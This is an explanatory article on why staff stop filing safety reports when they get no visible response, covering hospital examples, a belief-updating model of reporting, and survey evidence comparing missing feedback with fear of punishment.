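# Reporting fatigue when safety reports get no visible response

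## What happens to a safety report, and where the reply can fail

A safety report tells an organization about an error, a hazard, a near miss or some worrying behavior of a system. Hospitals, airlines, railways, shipping lines and offshore oil operators collect these reports from the people who do the work, because a nurse or a pilot notices dangers that managers are not there to see. Medicine adopted the practice from aviation and other hazardous industries on a large scale about twenty-five years ago. Staff of England's National Health Service (NHS) now file more than two million reports a year, according to *Closing investigations* (Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues, 2025).

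Feedback is anything the organization tells reporters after they file a report, from a bare acknowledgement to an account of what it changed. Many reporters get none, and some of them stop reporting. Researchers have studied, mostly in hospitals and aviation, how far the silence itself causes this, rather than the fear of getting into trouble. AI companies now face the same question with reports about what their models have done.

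### One report from filing to reply

In a hypothetical case, a nurse on a surgical ward reaches into the drug drawer at four in the morning for a weak heparin solution, which keeps a drip line from clotting, and picks up a vial a hundred times as strong. The two vials are the same size and have nearly the same blue label. The nurse rereads the label, puts the vial back and takes the right one.

Under *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization's guidance for hospitals and health ministries, this is a near miss, meaning an incident that did not reach the patient. If the nurse had injected the strong solution without ill effect, it would have been a "no harm incident", and if the patient had bled, it would have been a harmful incident.

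A nurse files a report at the end of the shift. The form has boxes for the time, place, type of event and likely cause, and a space for the nurse's own account. The report that enters the database is a first impression. WHO points out that a thousand reports may be a thousand people's opinions, formed within minutes of the event.

The reporter then receives an acknowledgement, in this case an automatic message with a reference number, which confirms only that the form arrived. Reporters in *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design* wanted that confirmation, but they also expected to learn whether a reviewer had looked at the report, what had caused the event and what would change.

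Next, a safety officer sorts the report by urgency. WHO mentions one large hospital in the English Midlands that receives 30,000 reports a year, about 82 a day, so somebody has to decide which get a full investigation, which get a short review and which are set aside to be studied together. The nurse's report would not rank high because the event hurt nobody. Until 2023, the national policy on serious incidents in the NHS reserved mandatory investigations mainly for events that had done harm.

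Suppose the report gets a short local investigation anyway. The ward manager and a pharmacist ask how the two vials ended up side by side, and learn that the pharmacy changed supplier in the spring. This can take days or months. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies of the NHS. In one of them, on radiation incidents, staff took 3.5 days on average to file a report, and investigators closed the case 17.9 days after that. For serious incidents, national policy allowed 60 working days, or six months if the investigators had to come from outside.

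Someone with authority over the drug stock then decides whether to act. If they decide to, the pharmacy could send a reminder to read labels carefully, but WHO considers training and new guidelines seldom effective alone. It could instead remove the strong vials from the ward drawers. Hospitals reduced accidental deaths from concentrated potassium in much this way, by locking it in cupboards and releasing it only on special authorization.

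Closure is the recorded end of a report's handling, with a decision and a reason. Organizations differ on when a report counts as closed. Under the old NHS policy, the body that paid for the care closed a serious investigation once it was satisfied with the final report and action plan. It monitored the plan afterwards, so a case could be closed while the hazard remained. WHO advises hospitals that run an emergency hotline for the gravest incidents to close those incidents only when they have controlled the risk. *Feedback from incident reporting* (Benn, Koutantji and colleagues, 2009) describes a stricter rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where staff considered the loop closed only after someone had told the original reporter what happened as a result.

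Telling the reporter and their colleagues what came of the report is usually the last step. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, places it in the final phase of the process, which it says some nurses call a "black hole". The step is easy to drop because it comes last and has no deadline of its own. Mesinioti and colleagues interviewed 49 NHS staff who handled serious incidents, and many described work that revolved around the deadlines for finishing investigations. A member of one patient safety team said the focus had been on getting an item to "be green", meaning completed. A governance manager elsewhere complained that senior people heard the results in meetings, and said of the staff who do the daily work, "where do they get to find out?"

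### Four failures that look alike from the ward

Six weeks have passed and the nurse has heard nothing since the automatic message. At least four different things may have happened.

A reply can fail because nobody has read the report, which sits in a queue behind several thousand others. WHO attributes the backlog to how hospitals set up and staff their systems. It does not accept that backlogs are simply an inevitable result of enthusiastic reporting, since most airlines collect large numbers of reports and still find the people to investigate most incidents.

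Or somebody read the report and rejected it without replying. The pharmacist looked at the two vials, decided the red cap on the strong one was enough warning, and marked the report "no further action". The pharmacist may be right, but the nurse never hears the reason and so cannot point out that the night staff take the caps off beforehand and line the vials up in a tray. WHO recommends that staff get feedback and encouragement even when their report is not selected for analysis.

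The reply can also fail when the pharmacy fixes the problem but nobody tells the person who reported it. In *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, the researchers call fixing the problem the best possible feedback, but they found that the obstetric and neonatal division struggled to tell reporters about fixes. The department had a newsletter called "Closing the Loop", but a bedside nurse found it too general to include anything about individual reports.

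A hospital may also accept a report and list an action, with a name and a date beside it, but leave the action undone. A senior manager told Mesinioti and colleagues that a women's and children's division had built up about 20 actions from its investigations, most of which were still waiting because the division had no staff to carry them out.

The nurse can judge what happened to the report only by checking the drawer. If the strong vials are gone, the nurse can guess that the report helped. If they are still there, the nurse cannot tell whether the report was unread, rejected or accepted. Many hazards, such as a fault in the prescribing software or a habit on another ward, do not give the person who reported them even this clue.

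Silence and inaction are therefore different. An organization can fix a problem without telling the reporter, or it can explain to the reporter why it will make no change. The health staff surveyed in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* complained about the two separately, with 19 remarks about reports that rarely led to concrete change and 12 about reporters who got no feedback. The remedies also differ. One message is enough after an unannounced repair, while a rejected report needs a reason. A message does not help if nobody has read or acted on the report, and a friendly automatic reply can hide either failure for a long time.

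### Five kinds of feedback

Benn and colleagues offer the most useful sorting of what can come back. They searched the medical literature, examined 23 healthcare reporting systems and interviewed 19 safety experts from aviation, shipping, rail, energy, offshore production and healthcare. They use "feedback" more widely than the definition above, so that it takes in the repair as well as the news of it, and they distinguish five modes, lettered A to E. In the heparin case these might be:

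- Mode A, an immediate response to the reporter. The safety officer acknowledges the report and rings the nurse to ask which drawer it was.
- Mode B, a rapid or provisional measure against the danger. The pharmacy moves the strong vials to a separate box that same morning.
- Mode C, information for all frontline staff. The monthly bulletin carries an item on look-alike heparin labels.
- Mode D, news for the reporter about progress and outcome. The nurse gets a note in week three that the pharmacy has written to the supplier, and another when the labels change.
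- Mode E, a lasting improvement in the way people work. The hospital stops stocking the strong solution on wards that do not need it.

Over 90% of the 23 systems put out newsletters or similar publications (mode C), and 70% could respond rapidly (mode B). Only nine (39%) told the original reporter about the outcome or progress of the case (mode D). All 23 had some way of improving clinical work, but Benn and colleagues had chosen them because published articles described one, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse on every count. Newsletters are probably more common than individual replies because they take less work. A hospital writes one newsletter a month but has to reply to each reporter separately.

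Mode D also requires that somebody know who filed the report. Benn and colleagues conclude that follow-up inside a hospital requires confidential reporting, where the safety office knows the reporter's name and protects it, rather than anonymous reporting. A hospital that uses anonymity to protect its staff loses the easiest way to reply to them.

The experts were convinced that quick responses and visible repairs keep people reporting, but they based this on professional experience, not measurement. Benn and colleagues say that nobody had yet systematically compared the kinds of feedback in healthcare.

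### Reporting fatigue and its lookalikes

Reporting fatigue is a fall in people's willingness to report after earlier reports got no visible response. A repair that the reporter never hears of can cause fatigue as readily as neglect can. Fatigue usually comes from futility, the belief that a report will change nothing. A nurse in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, said that when no feedback comes, "there is no point in me reporting something." Futility can exist without fatigue, because fatigue requires an earlier willingness to report that has since fallen. A new employee, for example, may pick up the belief from colleagues in the first week, before filing anything.

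Other causes keep reports away too, and they call for other cures. The nurse with the heparin might stay quiet for any of these reasons:

| Cause of low reporting | What the nurse might think | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting fatigue | "I told them in March and heard nothing." | A reply, a repair the nurse can see |
| Fear of punishment | "They will ask why I picked up the wrong vial." | Just culture |
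| A form that takes too long | "It is twenty minutes of typing and my shift is over." | A shorter form, time to fill it in |
| Not recognizing the event as reportable | "I put it back, so nothing happened." | Training, clear definitions |

Fear of punishment is the expectation that reporting will bring discipline, blame, legal trouble or damage to a career. The standard remedy is a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still acting on recklessness. The nurse who took the wrong vial at four in the morning made an honest mistake and would be protected. A nurse who drew up heparin while drunk would not. WHO wants organizations to write this protection into their policies, and legislators to write it into law where necessary, with exceptions only for wilful misconduct and reckless behavior. Such a policy can work. In one study reviewed by Louch and colleagues, ambulance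 staff said that fear of reporting had once been widespread but had since eased. But a just culture only protects the nurse from punishment, and a hospital could have an exemplary one without ever answering a report or doing anything about the vials.

The form is a more mundane obstacle. Staff at a mental health trust in the same review named time as the biggest barrier to reporting, and resented typing in information that the hospital already held in other systems. Staff may also not recognize a slip as something to report, because catching one's own mistake can feel like ordinary competence. Louch and colleagues cite a survey in which staff who had received training were more likely to submit reports, but only 28% of those who had submitted one had received feedback. One workforce can therefore have several of these problems at once.

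Reporting fatigue is also different from overload among the people who read reports. Staff told Mesinioti and colleagues that they ran investigations on top of full-time jobs, and one trust had to produce 44 separate reports on pressure ulcers in a year, often listing the same five or six contributing factors. Overload can still contribute to reporting fatigue, because when overloaded readers do not reply, people send fewer reports. The queue then shortens, which the safety office could mistake for progress.

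### Near misses, and what a falling count means

Organizations ask for reports of near misses because the drawer that nearly caused an overdose tonight can cause one next month, and whether it does depends a good deal on luck. Safety researchers have long considered the severity of an outcome a poor guide to how safe a system is, as Mesinioti and colleagues note in criticizing the NHS policy of investigating mainly where harm had occurred. A near miss also lets the hospital learn before anyone is harmed. But it is the easiest kind of event to keep to oneself, because no patient complains, no relative asks questions, and the hospital has no other trace of it if the nurse says nothing.

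This is why the number of reports is such a treacherous statistic. It is the product of two quantities, the number of events and the share of them that people report:

reports = events × share reported

WHO cites studies in which reporting systems picked up only 7–15% of adverse events to begin with. A ward with 100 events a month whose staff report 10% of them would produce ten reports. If a year later the ward is short of nurses and has 120 events a month, but discouraged staff report only 5% of them, it would produce six. Reports would have fallen by 40% while events had risen by 20%, and a manager who looked only at the reports would conclude that the ward had become safer.

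The manager would sometimes be right, since reports about the strong heparin ought to stop if the pharmacy takes it away. But the count alone cannot show whether fewer events occurred or people reported a smaller share of them. Nor can it show that fatigue is the cause, since fear, a longer form or poorer training would also shrink the share reported. To establish that people have stopped reporting because nobody answered them, a researcher needs an independent measure of how many events occurred, such as a review of patient records, and some evidence of why people stopped.

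## Why an unanswered report should lower the chance of the next one

A month after the heparin report, the same nurse finds a drip pump whose alarm doesn't sound. The form takes twenty minutes to fill out, and nobody has answered the last one. The nurse has to guess whether a second report would lead to anything, and the only evidence is that the first got no response.

Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2017) put this reasoning into a small mathematical model in *Escaping the Valley of Disengagement*. They were studying how to get residents of Kampala, the capital of Uganda, to tell the city about problems with rubbish collection, but the model fits anyone who can choose whether to report, has to spend time or effort to do so, and hopes for a response.

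### The decision to file

In the model, a person files a report when

p × v ≥ c

In this model, a person files a report as long as p is at least c/v, where p is the person's estimate of the chance of a response, v is what a response would be worth to them, including the good it would do for others, and c is the time and trouble of reporting. If v is 3 and c is 1, a response would be worth three times the effort of filing, so the person files as long as p is at least 1/3.

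Experience changes p, which Buntaine and colleagues represent with a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. The person's best guess is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β). A response adds one to α, and an unanswered report adds one to β. Someone who starts at Beta(2,2) therefore reasons as if they had already seen four reports, two of which got a response.

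Only people who file a report can update their belief. Once p falls below c/v, a person stops filing and p stops changing. If the hospital later began answering every report within a day, a nurse who had stopped filing would never find out. Buntaine and colleagues call this the valley of disengagement. In the published version of the paper, *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (2019), they point out that without reports the organization does not know what to repair, and people take the lack of repairs as proof that they were right to give up.

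### Three silent reports

Suppose the nurse sets v at 3 and c at 1 and starts from Beta(2,2), so p is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. The first report is worth filing because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than c. One silence lowers p to 2/5, or 0.40. A second lowers it to 2/6, or 0.33, which is exactly the threshold, so the nurse files a third report. After the third silence p is 2/7, or 0.29, and the nurse stops. If one of the three reports had brought a visible reply, p would be 3/7, or 0.43, and the nurse would keep filing.

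With these numbers, a nurse who has never had a reply gives up after three unanswered reports. Each reply raises that limit by two, to five after one reply and seven after two. To keep this nurse reporting indefinitely, the hospital has to respond to about one report in three.

The nurse also has to notice the response. Buntaine and colleagues distinguish the actual response rate from the perceived one, because people may miss a response or fail to connect it with their own report. If a hospital acted on 60% of reports but reporters saw only half of those repairs, the nurse would perceive a rate of 30% and eventually stop reporting. The Kampala researchers therefore thought an organization needs both messages and repairs. People soon stop believing messages if nothing changes, and they can't tell that their report led to a repair unless someone says so.

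The stopping point moves a long way when the costs and values change:

| Change to the example | Belief needed to file | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | Stops after 3 silences |
| The form costs half as much (c = 0.5) | 1/6 | Stops after 9 silences |
| A response is worth twice as much (v = 6) | 1/6 | Stops after 9 silences |
| A response is worth half as much (v = 1.5) | 2/3 | Never files |
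| The nurse has long experience of a hospital that responds half the time (Beta(20,20)) | 1/3 | Stops after 21 silences |

Fatigue should therefore reduce some kinds of report more than others. A nurse whose belief that a report will get a response has stuck at 0.29 will still report any hazard for which a response is worth at least 3.5. Reports of minor hazards and near misses should disappear first, while reports of grave events continue, and a good reply to one of those could lead the nurse to report the lesser ones again.

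### Slow replies count as silence

Buntaine and colleagues then simulated the model with a government that responded to 80% of reports. Every simulated resident faced a cost of 1. The researchers drew starting beliefs at random between 0.1 and 0.9, and the value of a response between 1 and 5. Given those ranges, about 38% of residents started below their threshold and would never have tested the government, even though it usually responded. In a second version, representing people who cared more about the service, values ran from 3 to 7 and the share who would never start fell to about 14%.

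They also delayed the responses by different numbers of periods. In their trials, a period was the two or three days between requests for reports. The longer the delay, the more people dropped out. When responses came late, only residents who had begun with very high hopes kept reporting.

The worked example shows why delay does so much damage. If the hospital answers 80% of reports at once, the nurse will start with three silences in a row only once in 125 times. If each answer takes longer to arrive than the nurse takes to file three reports, three silences are certain. The old NHS policy allowed six months for serious incidents that needed outside investigators. By then, a nurse who files once a month and counts a month without an answer as silence would have stopped reporting. A late answer could still revive the belief, if someone sent it.

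The simulation is an illustration, since Buntaine and colleagues chose its numbers. In their trial in Kampala, replies had the largest positive effect on the people who had been reporting longest, as the model predicts, but the researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs directly.

### Fear is a separate cost

The Kampala model contains no punishment, and residents there reported anonymously. A nurse may have more to lose. The simplest way to add this is a further cost f, the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad it would be, so that the nurse files when

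p × v ≥ c + f

If f is 1, which could stand for a one-in-ten chance of trouble that the nurse rates at 10, the burden of the first report rises to 2. Its expected benefit is still 1.5, so the nurse never files. A promise to answer every report does not directly help this nurse, who has sent no report to answer.

Now suppose the hospital adopts a just culture and the nurse believes in it, so that f falls to 0. The nurse starts filing, hears nothing three times and stops. The safety office would see reports rise after the new policy and then fall, and might conclude that the policy's effect had worn off, when in fact the nurse was no longer afraid but had learned that nobody answers. Protection from punishment lets the nurse start reporting, but the nurse also needs replies to keep reporting.

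Fear and futility also interact. If the policy removes only half the fear, so that f is 0.5, the threshold is 1/2, and the nurse files once and gives up when that report gets no response. Fear can also perpetuate itself, as futility does, because someone who never files never learns that the hospital has stopped punishing people.

Research on employees supports the idea that perceived impact and psychological safety are separate influences on whether people speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier studies of how much people speak up at work and how much they hold back. Speaking up was more strongly related to perceived impact, meaning how far people thought they could change anything, than to psychological safety, the belief that taking a risk will not bring punishment or humiliation. The reverse was true of holding back. According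 to Psych Safety, a website that summarizes research on the subject, the 162 papers showed that impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up and safety for 28%, while safety accounted for 85% of the explained variation in holding back and impact for 11%.

This does not fit the inequality perfectly. In the inequality, fear and futility affect the same decision, so each should influence speaking up and holding back about equally. Sherf and colleagues found that the two behaviors were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.15). This can happen because people face many issues and treat them differently. A nurse might freely report broken pumps, where the only deterrent is that nobody answers, but say nothing about a senior surgeon's mistakes. The model is best applied to one kind of hazard at a time.

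*Voice Resilience*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University (King, 2015), comes closer to testing whether getting no response changes what people believe about speaking up. King had 324 students imagine working for a marketing firm and suggest improvements to a campaign. Three to five days later, they learned that the firm would not use their ideas. Most received one of several explanations from the supervisor, but one group received no response at all. Getting no response lowered students' belief that speaking up does any good, and this belief predicted further suggestions better than feeling safe did. The support is modest because the boss was imaginary, each group had only 25 to 35 students, and the tests of the thesis's main hypotheses lost statistical significance when King left out the control variables.

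### Resigned and self-protective silence

Organizational psychologists drew much the same distinction without the arithmetic. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, introduced that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about problems, which they attributed to forces within the organization rather than to individual timidity. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the theory, they describe a shared perception that speaking up is "dangerous and/or futile". They trace this perception partly to managers, who tend to dislike bad news from below and dismiss it as inaccurate or self-interested. Managers may then mistake the resulting quiet for agreement and success.

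Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, distinguished two kinds of silence, quiescence and acquiescence. According to Psych Safety's summary of their chapter, quiescent people know that something is wrong and could be different, but they keep quiet, uncomfortably, out of fear, anger or cynicism. Acquiescent people have accepted the situation as normal and hardly think about alternatives. *Echoes of Silence* (2013), which reports two experiments and a survey of 308 working adults, uses a simpler distinction in which acquiescent silence comes from futility and quiescent silence from fear of sanctions.

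Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, called the fearful kind defensive silence, kept the name acquiescent for the resigned kind, and added a third, prosocial silence. This is withholding something for the benefit of others, as when a nurse does not report a colleague's slip out of loyalty. It has no clear place in the inequality, since the person expects neither punishment nor neglect. Van Dyne and colleagues also argued that observers are more likely to misread people's motives for silence than their motives for speaking, because silence gives them so little evidence. A ward manager who sees no reports could easily try to reassure nurses who are not afraid.

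In the model, defensive silence corresponds to a high f and acquiescent silence to a low p. The model makes resignation easier to reverse than psychologists expect. If a nurse who stopped reporting at 0.29 counted one good reply to a colleague as evidence, the nurse's belief would rise to 3/8, or 0.375, which is back above the threshold. Pinder and Harlos thought small events could move the quiescent quickly, but that only something large and public would move the acquiescent, who first have to stop regarding the situation as inevitable. Morrison and Milliken likewise thought it extremely hard to restore people's faith in a system once they distrust it.

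If the psychologists are right, answering people who still report should take an organization much less effort than winning back those who have stopped. But Pinder and Harlos offered no data, and they were writing about people who had suffered an injustice themselves, not staff who had noticed a hazard.

### What the model leaves out

Many people report because they think they ought to, whether or not anyone responds. The value v already includes concern for others, but it counts only if somebody responds, so a sense of duty needs its own term, a fixed amount d added to the benefit side. With d at 0.2, the nurse in the example files one more report before giving up. With d at 1, enough to offset the whole burden of reporting, the nurse never stops. Members of a profession with a strong sense of duty could therefore keep reporting through a long silence before their reports declined, and the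 safety office would have no warning in the meantime.

Like a sense of duty, a mandatory reporting rule can keep people reporting even when they doubt that they will get a useful response, because the consequences of not reporting can outweigh that doubt. This depends on someone else being able to discover the omission, so a mandatory rule probably protects against fatigue best for harmful events and least for near misses.

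People also learn from each other, but the model includes only what they learn from their own reports. Morrison and Milliken thought that employees get many of their beliefs about speaking up second-hand. If managers ignore a few people's comments on one policy, others may conclude that managers ignore everything. A new nurse who hears three colleagues complain of unanswered reports, and treats their experience as first-hand, starts at 0.29 and never files a report.

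Learning from colleagues can also help, since someone who has stopped reporting may hear of a repair on another ward and start again, a possibility the basic model lacks. The Kampala researchers saw a drawback in this, because people may leave reporting to others if they expect the organization to respond to those reports. That could be a reason to reply to individuals as well as publishing a newsletter.

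In the model, a report brings either a response or nothing, so a refusal with a reason has no obvious place. If the pharmacist writes back that the red cap on the strong heparin is warning enough, the vials stay where they are, but the nurse knows that somebody read the report. The model could allow for this by giving the nurse a second belief, about the chance of getting an answer, and making an answer worth 0.4 by itself. If both beliefs start at Beta(2,2), the nurse still stops reporting after three unanswered reports. If the hospital turns down every report but always explains why, the nurse files five before giving up. In this example, explanations delay fatigue but cannot prevent it if nothing ever changes.

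Research outside safety reporting also suggests that the response people get affects whether they contribute again. *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say "No Thanks"*, from the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, describes its authors' research on more than 70,000 organizations that asked the public for ideas. About 88% of people got no response to their first idea, and those who heard nothing were less likely to send a second. Even a bare rejection did better than silence, and a rejection with an explanation did better still. Sunil Wattal and Aleksi Aaltonen studied rejected questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Messages that better explained the rejection raised the share of people who stayed by about 21.7 percentage points, according to Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again* (2025).

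It is less clear what makes an explanation work. The crowdsourcing researchers found that it made no difference how closely a rejection engaged with the idea, but that writing in a style similar to the contributor's did help. *Voice resilience* (King, Ryan and Van Dyne, 2019) reports a laboratory study and a field study in which considerate explanations led people to speak up again, while specific ones made no difference. The considerate explanations worked by making people feel safer, so a kind refusal may affect f in the inequality more than p.

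## What hospital staff say stops them reporting

Most research on why hospital staff do not report relies on asking them. Researchers give nurses and doctors a list of possible reasons and count how many agree with each, or hold small group discussions. The answers can show how common each complaint is, and whether staff who hear nothing back have also concluded that reporting is useless. Because people do not always know or admit why they did not report, these studies cannot prove that the lack of response reduces reporting.

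### Nineteen reasons in South Australia

Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals between November 2001 and June 2003. About 73% of the staff they invited replied. The anonymous questionnaire, which also supplied the starting measurements for a later controlled trial, listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting. Staff rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Ten of the 19 bear most directly on silence, fear and the trouble of filing:

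| Statement (shortened) | Doctors who agreed | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I never get any feedback on what action is taken | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| The form takes too long | 54.2% | 44.1% |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| I forget when the ward is busy | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| Junior staff often get unfair blame | 31.0% | 25.6% |
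| Reporting is unlikely to lead to system changes | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| I am worried about litigation | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3% | 18.1% |

In both professions, more respondents agreed with the statement about missing feedback than with any other. Overall, about 61% agreed with it. Evans and colleagues wrote that almost two thirds of respondents believed missing feedback was the greatest deterrent, but respondents were not asked to choose the greatest.

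Only half as many thought reporting was unlikely to change anything as said they never heard back. Among nurses the gap was 32 percentage points, so at least 32% of nurses said they never heard back but did not agree that reports were unlikely to lead to change. That is more than half of the nurses who said they never heard back. Buntaine and colleagues' model predicts that these nurses would lose faith in reporting, but apparently they had not, or not yet. Some may have seen repairs on their own ward, and others may have wanted to know what became of their report without judging the system by whether they got an answer.

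The statement about near misses may be a better sign that nurses find reporting futile. Nearly half saw no point in reporting a near miss, which fits the model's prediction that people stop reporting lesser hazards first. Nurses with more than five years' experience agreed more often than newer ones (52.5% against 44.0%), possibly because their reports had gone unanswered for years. But they could also have picked up this view from older colleagues, and Evans and colleagues reported no difference by experience on any other statement, including the one about system changes.

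"I never get any feedback" also describes an experience, which may not be the reason someone doesn't report. The researchers asked how far each statement acted as a deterrent, but a nurse who fills in every form and never hears back could truthfully tick "strongly agree". A midwife interviewed for *Beyond the report*, a 2026 study of maternity services, for example, had filed "quite a lot" of reports, often with recommendations, and could not recall any response.

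Only 115 of the South Australian doctors had ever filed a report, but 170 rated the statement about feedback, so at least 55 of those who rated it had never filed one. Any of these doctors who agreed with the statement may have been repeating what colleagues said. What they heard could still discourage them from filing a first report, but that would not be fatigue.

### Did legal protection keep fear low?

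Fear ranked low on the South Australian list of barriers to reporting, possibly in part because the hospitals' reporting system gave statutory immunity to people who filed reports. Staff without this legal protection might well answer differently.

The answers only weakly support this explanation. Immunity should ease worries about lawsuits most, yet doctors worried about litigation more than twice as often as about discipline. Staff may not have known about the protection, or may not have trusted it. In March 2002, while the survey was under way, Kingston, Evans and colleagues held five focus groups with 33 doctors and nurses from three public hospitals in Adelaide, the state capital (*Attitudes of doctors and nurses towards incident reporting*, 2004). The doctors thought the process did not guarantee them legal protection. "Unless you have protected, confidential information, you don't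 get the facts," one consultant said. The researchers recommended, among other things, explaining to staff the legal privilege they already had.

Nurses in the groups worried less about courts than about their employer, so legal immunity does little to address their fears. They spoke of black marks on their work records and threats to future jobs, and some junior nurses feared bullying. One complained that completed forms lay around where anybody could read them, and that people who saw a signature would wonder what the reporter had against them.

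Fear seems much more common in these conversations than on the questionnaire, although three researchers worked on both. The method probably explains some of the difference. A group can spend ten minutes on one person's frightening story, whereas on a form the people who aren't frightened tick "disagree" and their answers count as much as anyone else's. Evans and colleagues also acknowledged that staff might have given the more respectable answer even on an anonymous form.

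### The evidence that puts fear first

Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, ranked the barriers differently. They reviewed 110 articles published between 1980 and May 2014, with more than 29,000 participants, and sorted 748 mentions of things that discouraged reporting into nine categories. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions (21.5%). The reporting process was second with 110, mostly about the time and complexity of the forms. Lack of feedback had 26 mentions in the organizational factors category, which ranked seventh.

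Part of that gap depends on how the researchers drew their categories. Their fear category covers lawsuits, blame, colleagues' judgment, and damage to relationships and careers. They split complaints about silence and inaction across two categories. The organizational category includes 26 mentions of missing feedback, seven of a lack of learning, seven of poor use of the data and five of how managers responded to reports. The category for individual characteristics includes another 53 mentions of staff placing little value on reporting, typically because they thought it did not lead to improvement. Together these make 98 mentions, which would rank third, not far behind the forms. Even this total, which is too high because some of the 53 must reflect other reasons, is well below the total for fear.

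The same review includes 13 mentions of fear encouraging people to report, usually because they wanted protection from litigation or blame. A junior nurse in Adelaide explained that you fill in a form "to cover yourself". Another 12 mentions came from findings that fear made no difference. Feedback was mentioned 29 times as encouraging reporting, and non-punitive policies 22 times.

The highest figure for fear comes from Uganda. In *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, Turyahabwe, Mwesigwa and colleagues (2020) surveyed 158 staff at Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital. Of these, 86.7% agreed (65.2%) or strongly agreed (21.5%) that fear of punishment by the administration was a barrier to reporting.

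Between 77% and 87% of the Ugandan staff agreed with each of the six barriers on the questionnaire. Punishment ranked first when "agree" and "strongly agree" were combined, but last when only "strongly agree" was counted. Lack of knowledge about incidents ranked far ahead on that second measure, at 52.5%. None of the six barriers concerned feedback, so missing feedback could not have ranked first. The hospital also had no formal reporting structure, so staff had no established system from which to expect a reply.

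The same survey also asked what would encourage reporting. Almost all staff (98.7%) chose an environment without blame or shame, and more chose corrective action on reported incidents (86.1%) than good communication with an emphasis on feedback (60.8%). Turyahabwe and colleagues found no significant association between the barriers and actual reporting, but they used Bartlett's test, which does not measure whether people who fear punishment report less, so that link remains untested.

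### Counting mentions and counting people

Counting how often papers mention a barrier can produce a different ranking from counting how many staff report it, even when staff at every hospital feel the same way. Suppose three hospitals each survey 100 nurses with a questionnaire that has five statements about fear and one about missing feedback. At each hospital, 15 nurses agree with each fear statement and 60 agree with the feedback statement. A reviewer who counts barriers across the three papers records 15 mentions of fear and three of missing feedback, although in each paper missing feedback is four times as common a complaint as any single fear.

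Archer and colleagues counted repeated mentions within an article, so their total gives extra weight to topics that researchers split into many items. The South Australian questionnaire has about nine statements on blame, exposure or hostile colleagues and only one on feedback. Archer and colleagues call their count crude and accept that it may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Researchers who expect staff to be afraid will ask about fear in several ways, which raises the number of mentions.

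Percentages have the opposite weakness, because they count each fear separately. If 15 nurses agree with each of five statements about fear, they could be the same 15 people or 75 different ones. In the South Australian survey, between 21% and 57% of nurses had at least one of three worries (litigation, discipline or getting into trouble), depending on how much the groups overlapped. Even the top of that range is below the 61.8% who never got feedback, though including the other six statements about blame and exposure could raise the share with at least one fear. The number of people who agreed with any statement about fear would settle the matter, but Evans and colleagues published only the separate figures.

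The reasons staff give also depend on how the question is asked. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, a 2026 survey, covered 232 nurses who had come into contact with a patient's blood or body fluids and had not reported it. When they rated each reason separately, fear of being blamed or judged careless came first, with 44.8% strongly endorsing it, compared with 37.9% for a process that was too long or complicated. When they had to name the single most important reason, the process came first with 32 nurses, and 29 chose fear of blame. A difference of three nurses is too small to settle which reason matters more, and having to choose one reason probably split the frightened nurses among several different fears.

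The reasons a survey lists sometimes determine its results. *Knowledge, attitudes, practices towards medication errors and adverse drug reactions reporting*, a 2025 study from Dongola in Sudan, gave staff six reasons to choose from, and fear was not among them. It also offered "lack of reporting center or feedback" as a single option, which 26.2% chose, so we can't tell how many of them had a center but got no feedback from it.

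### Surveys that asked about both

A fairer comparison of lack of feedback and fear of punishment needs a survey that lists them as separate answers. Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues (2021), in *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, asked 208 physicians, nurses and pharmacists in four hospitals what kept them from reporting medication errors. The most common answer was lack of feedback (31.3%), followed by long and complex forms (30.3%), while 18.8% named fear of punishment. When asked what would improve reporting, 24.5% suggested proper feedback and only 5.8% suggested an end to punishment and blame.

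Only two more people cited feedback than cited the forms, 65 against 63. Feedback's lead over fear is more reliable, though the sample is weak. Of the 470 staff the researchers approached, 255 declined, and the pandemic ended the fieldwork before they reached their target of 377. Frightened staff may have been among those who declined.

The Kuwaiti figures also show that a one-time survey can reveal little about reporting fatigue. Only 47 of the 208 had filed a report in the previous year, so at least 18 of the 65 who blamed missing feedback had filed nothing that year. They may have reported earlier, received no response and given up, which would be reporting fatigue. Or they may never have reported but heard from others that nobody responds. Alsaleh and colleagues asked about only a single year, and distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people over time.

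*Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, a 2026 survey of 385 UK radiographers, found a similar balance when it asked why people had not reported bullying or had delayed doing so. Respondents could choose several reasons. The most common was lack of trust in the reporting system (27.8%), followed by the belief that nothing would change (26.0%) and fear of retaliation (23.4%). Fear was about as common as the belief that nothing would change, although one would expect it to weigh more heavily here than with a mislabelled vial, because a bullying report accuses somebody at work.

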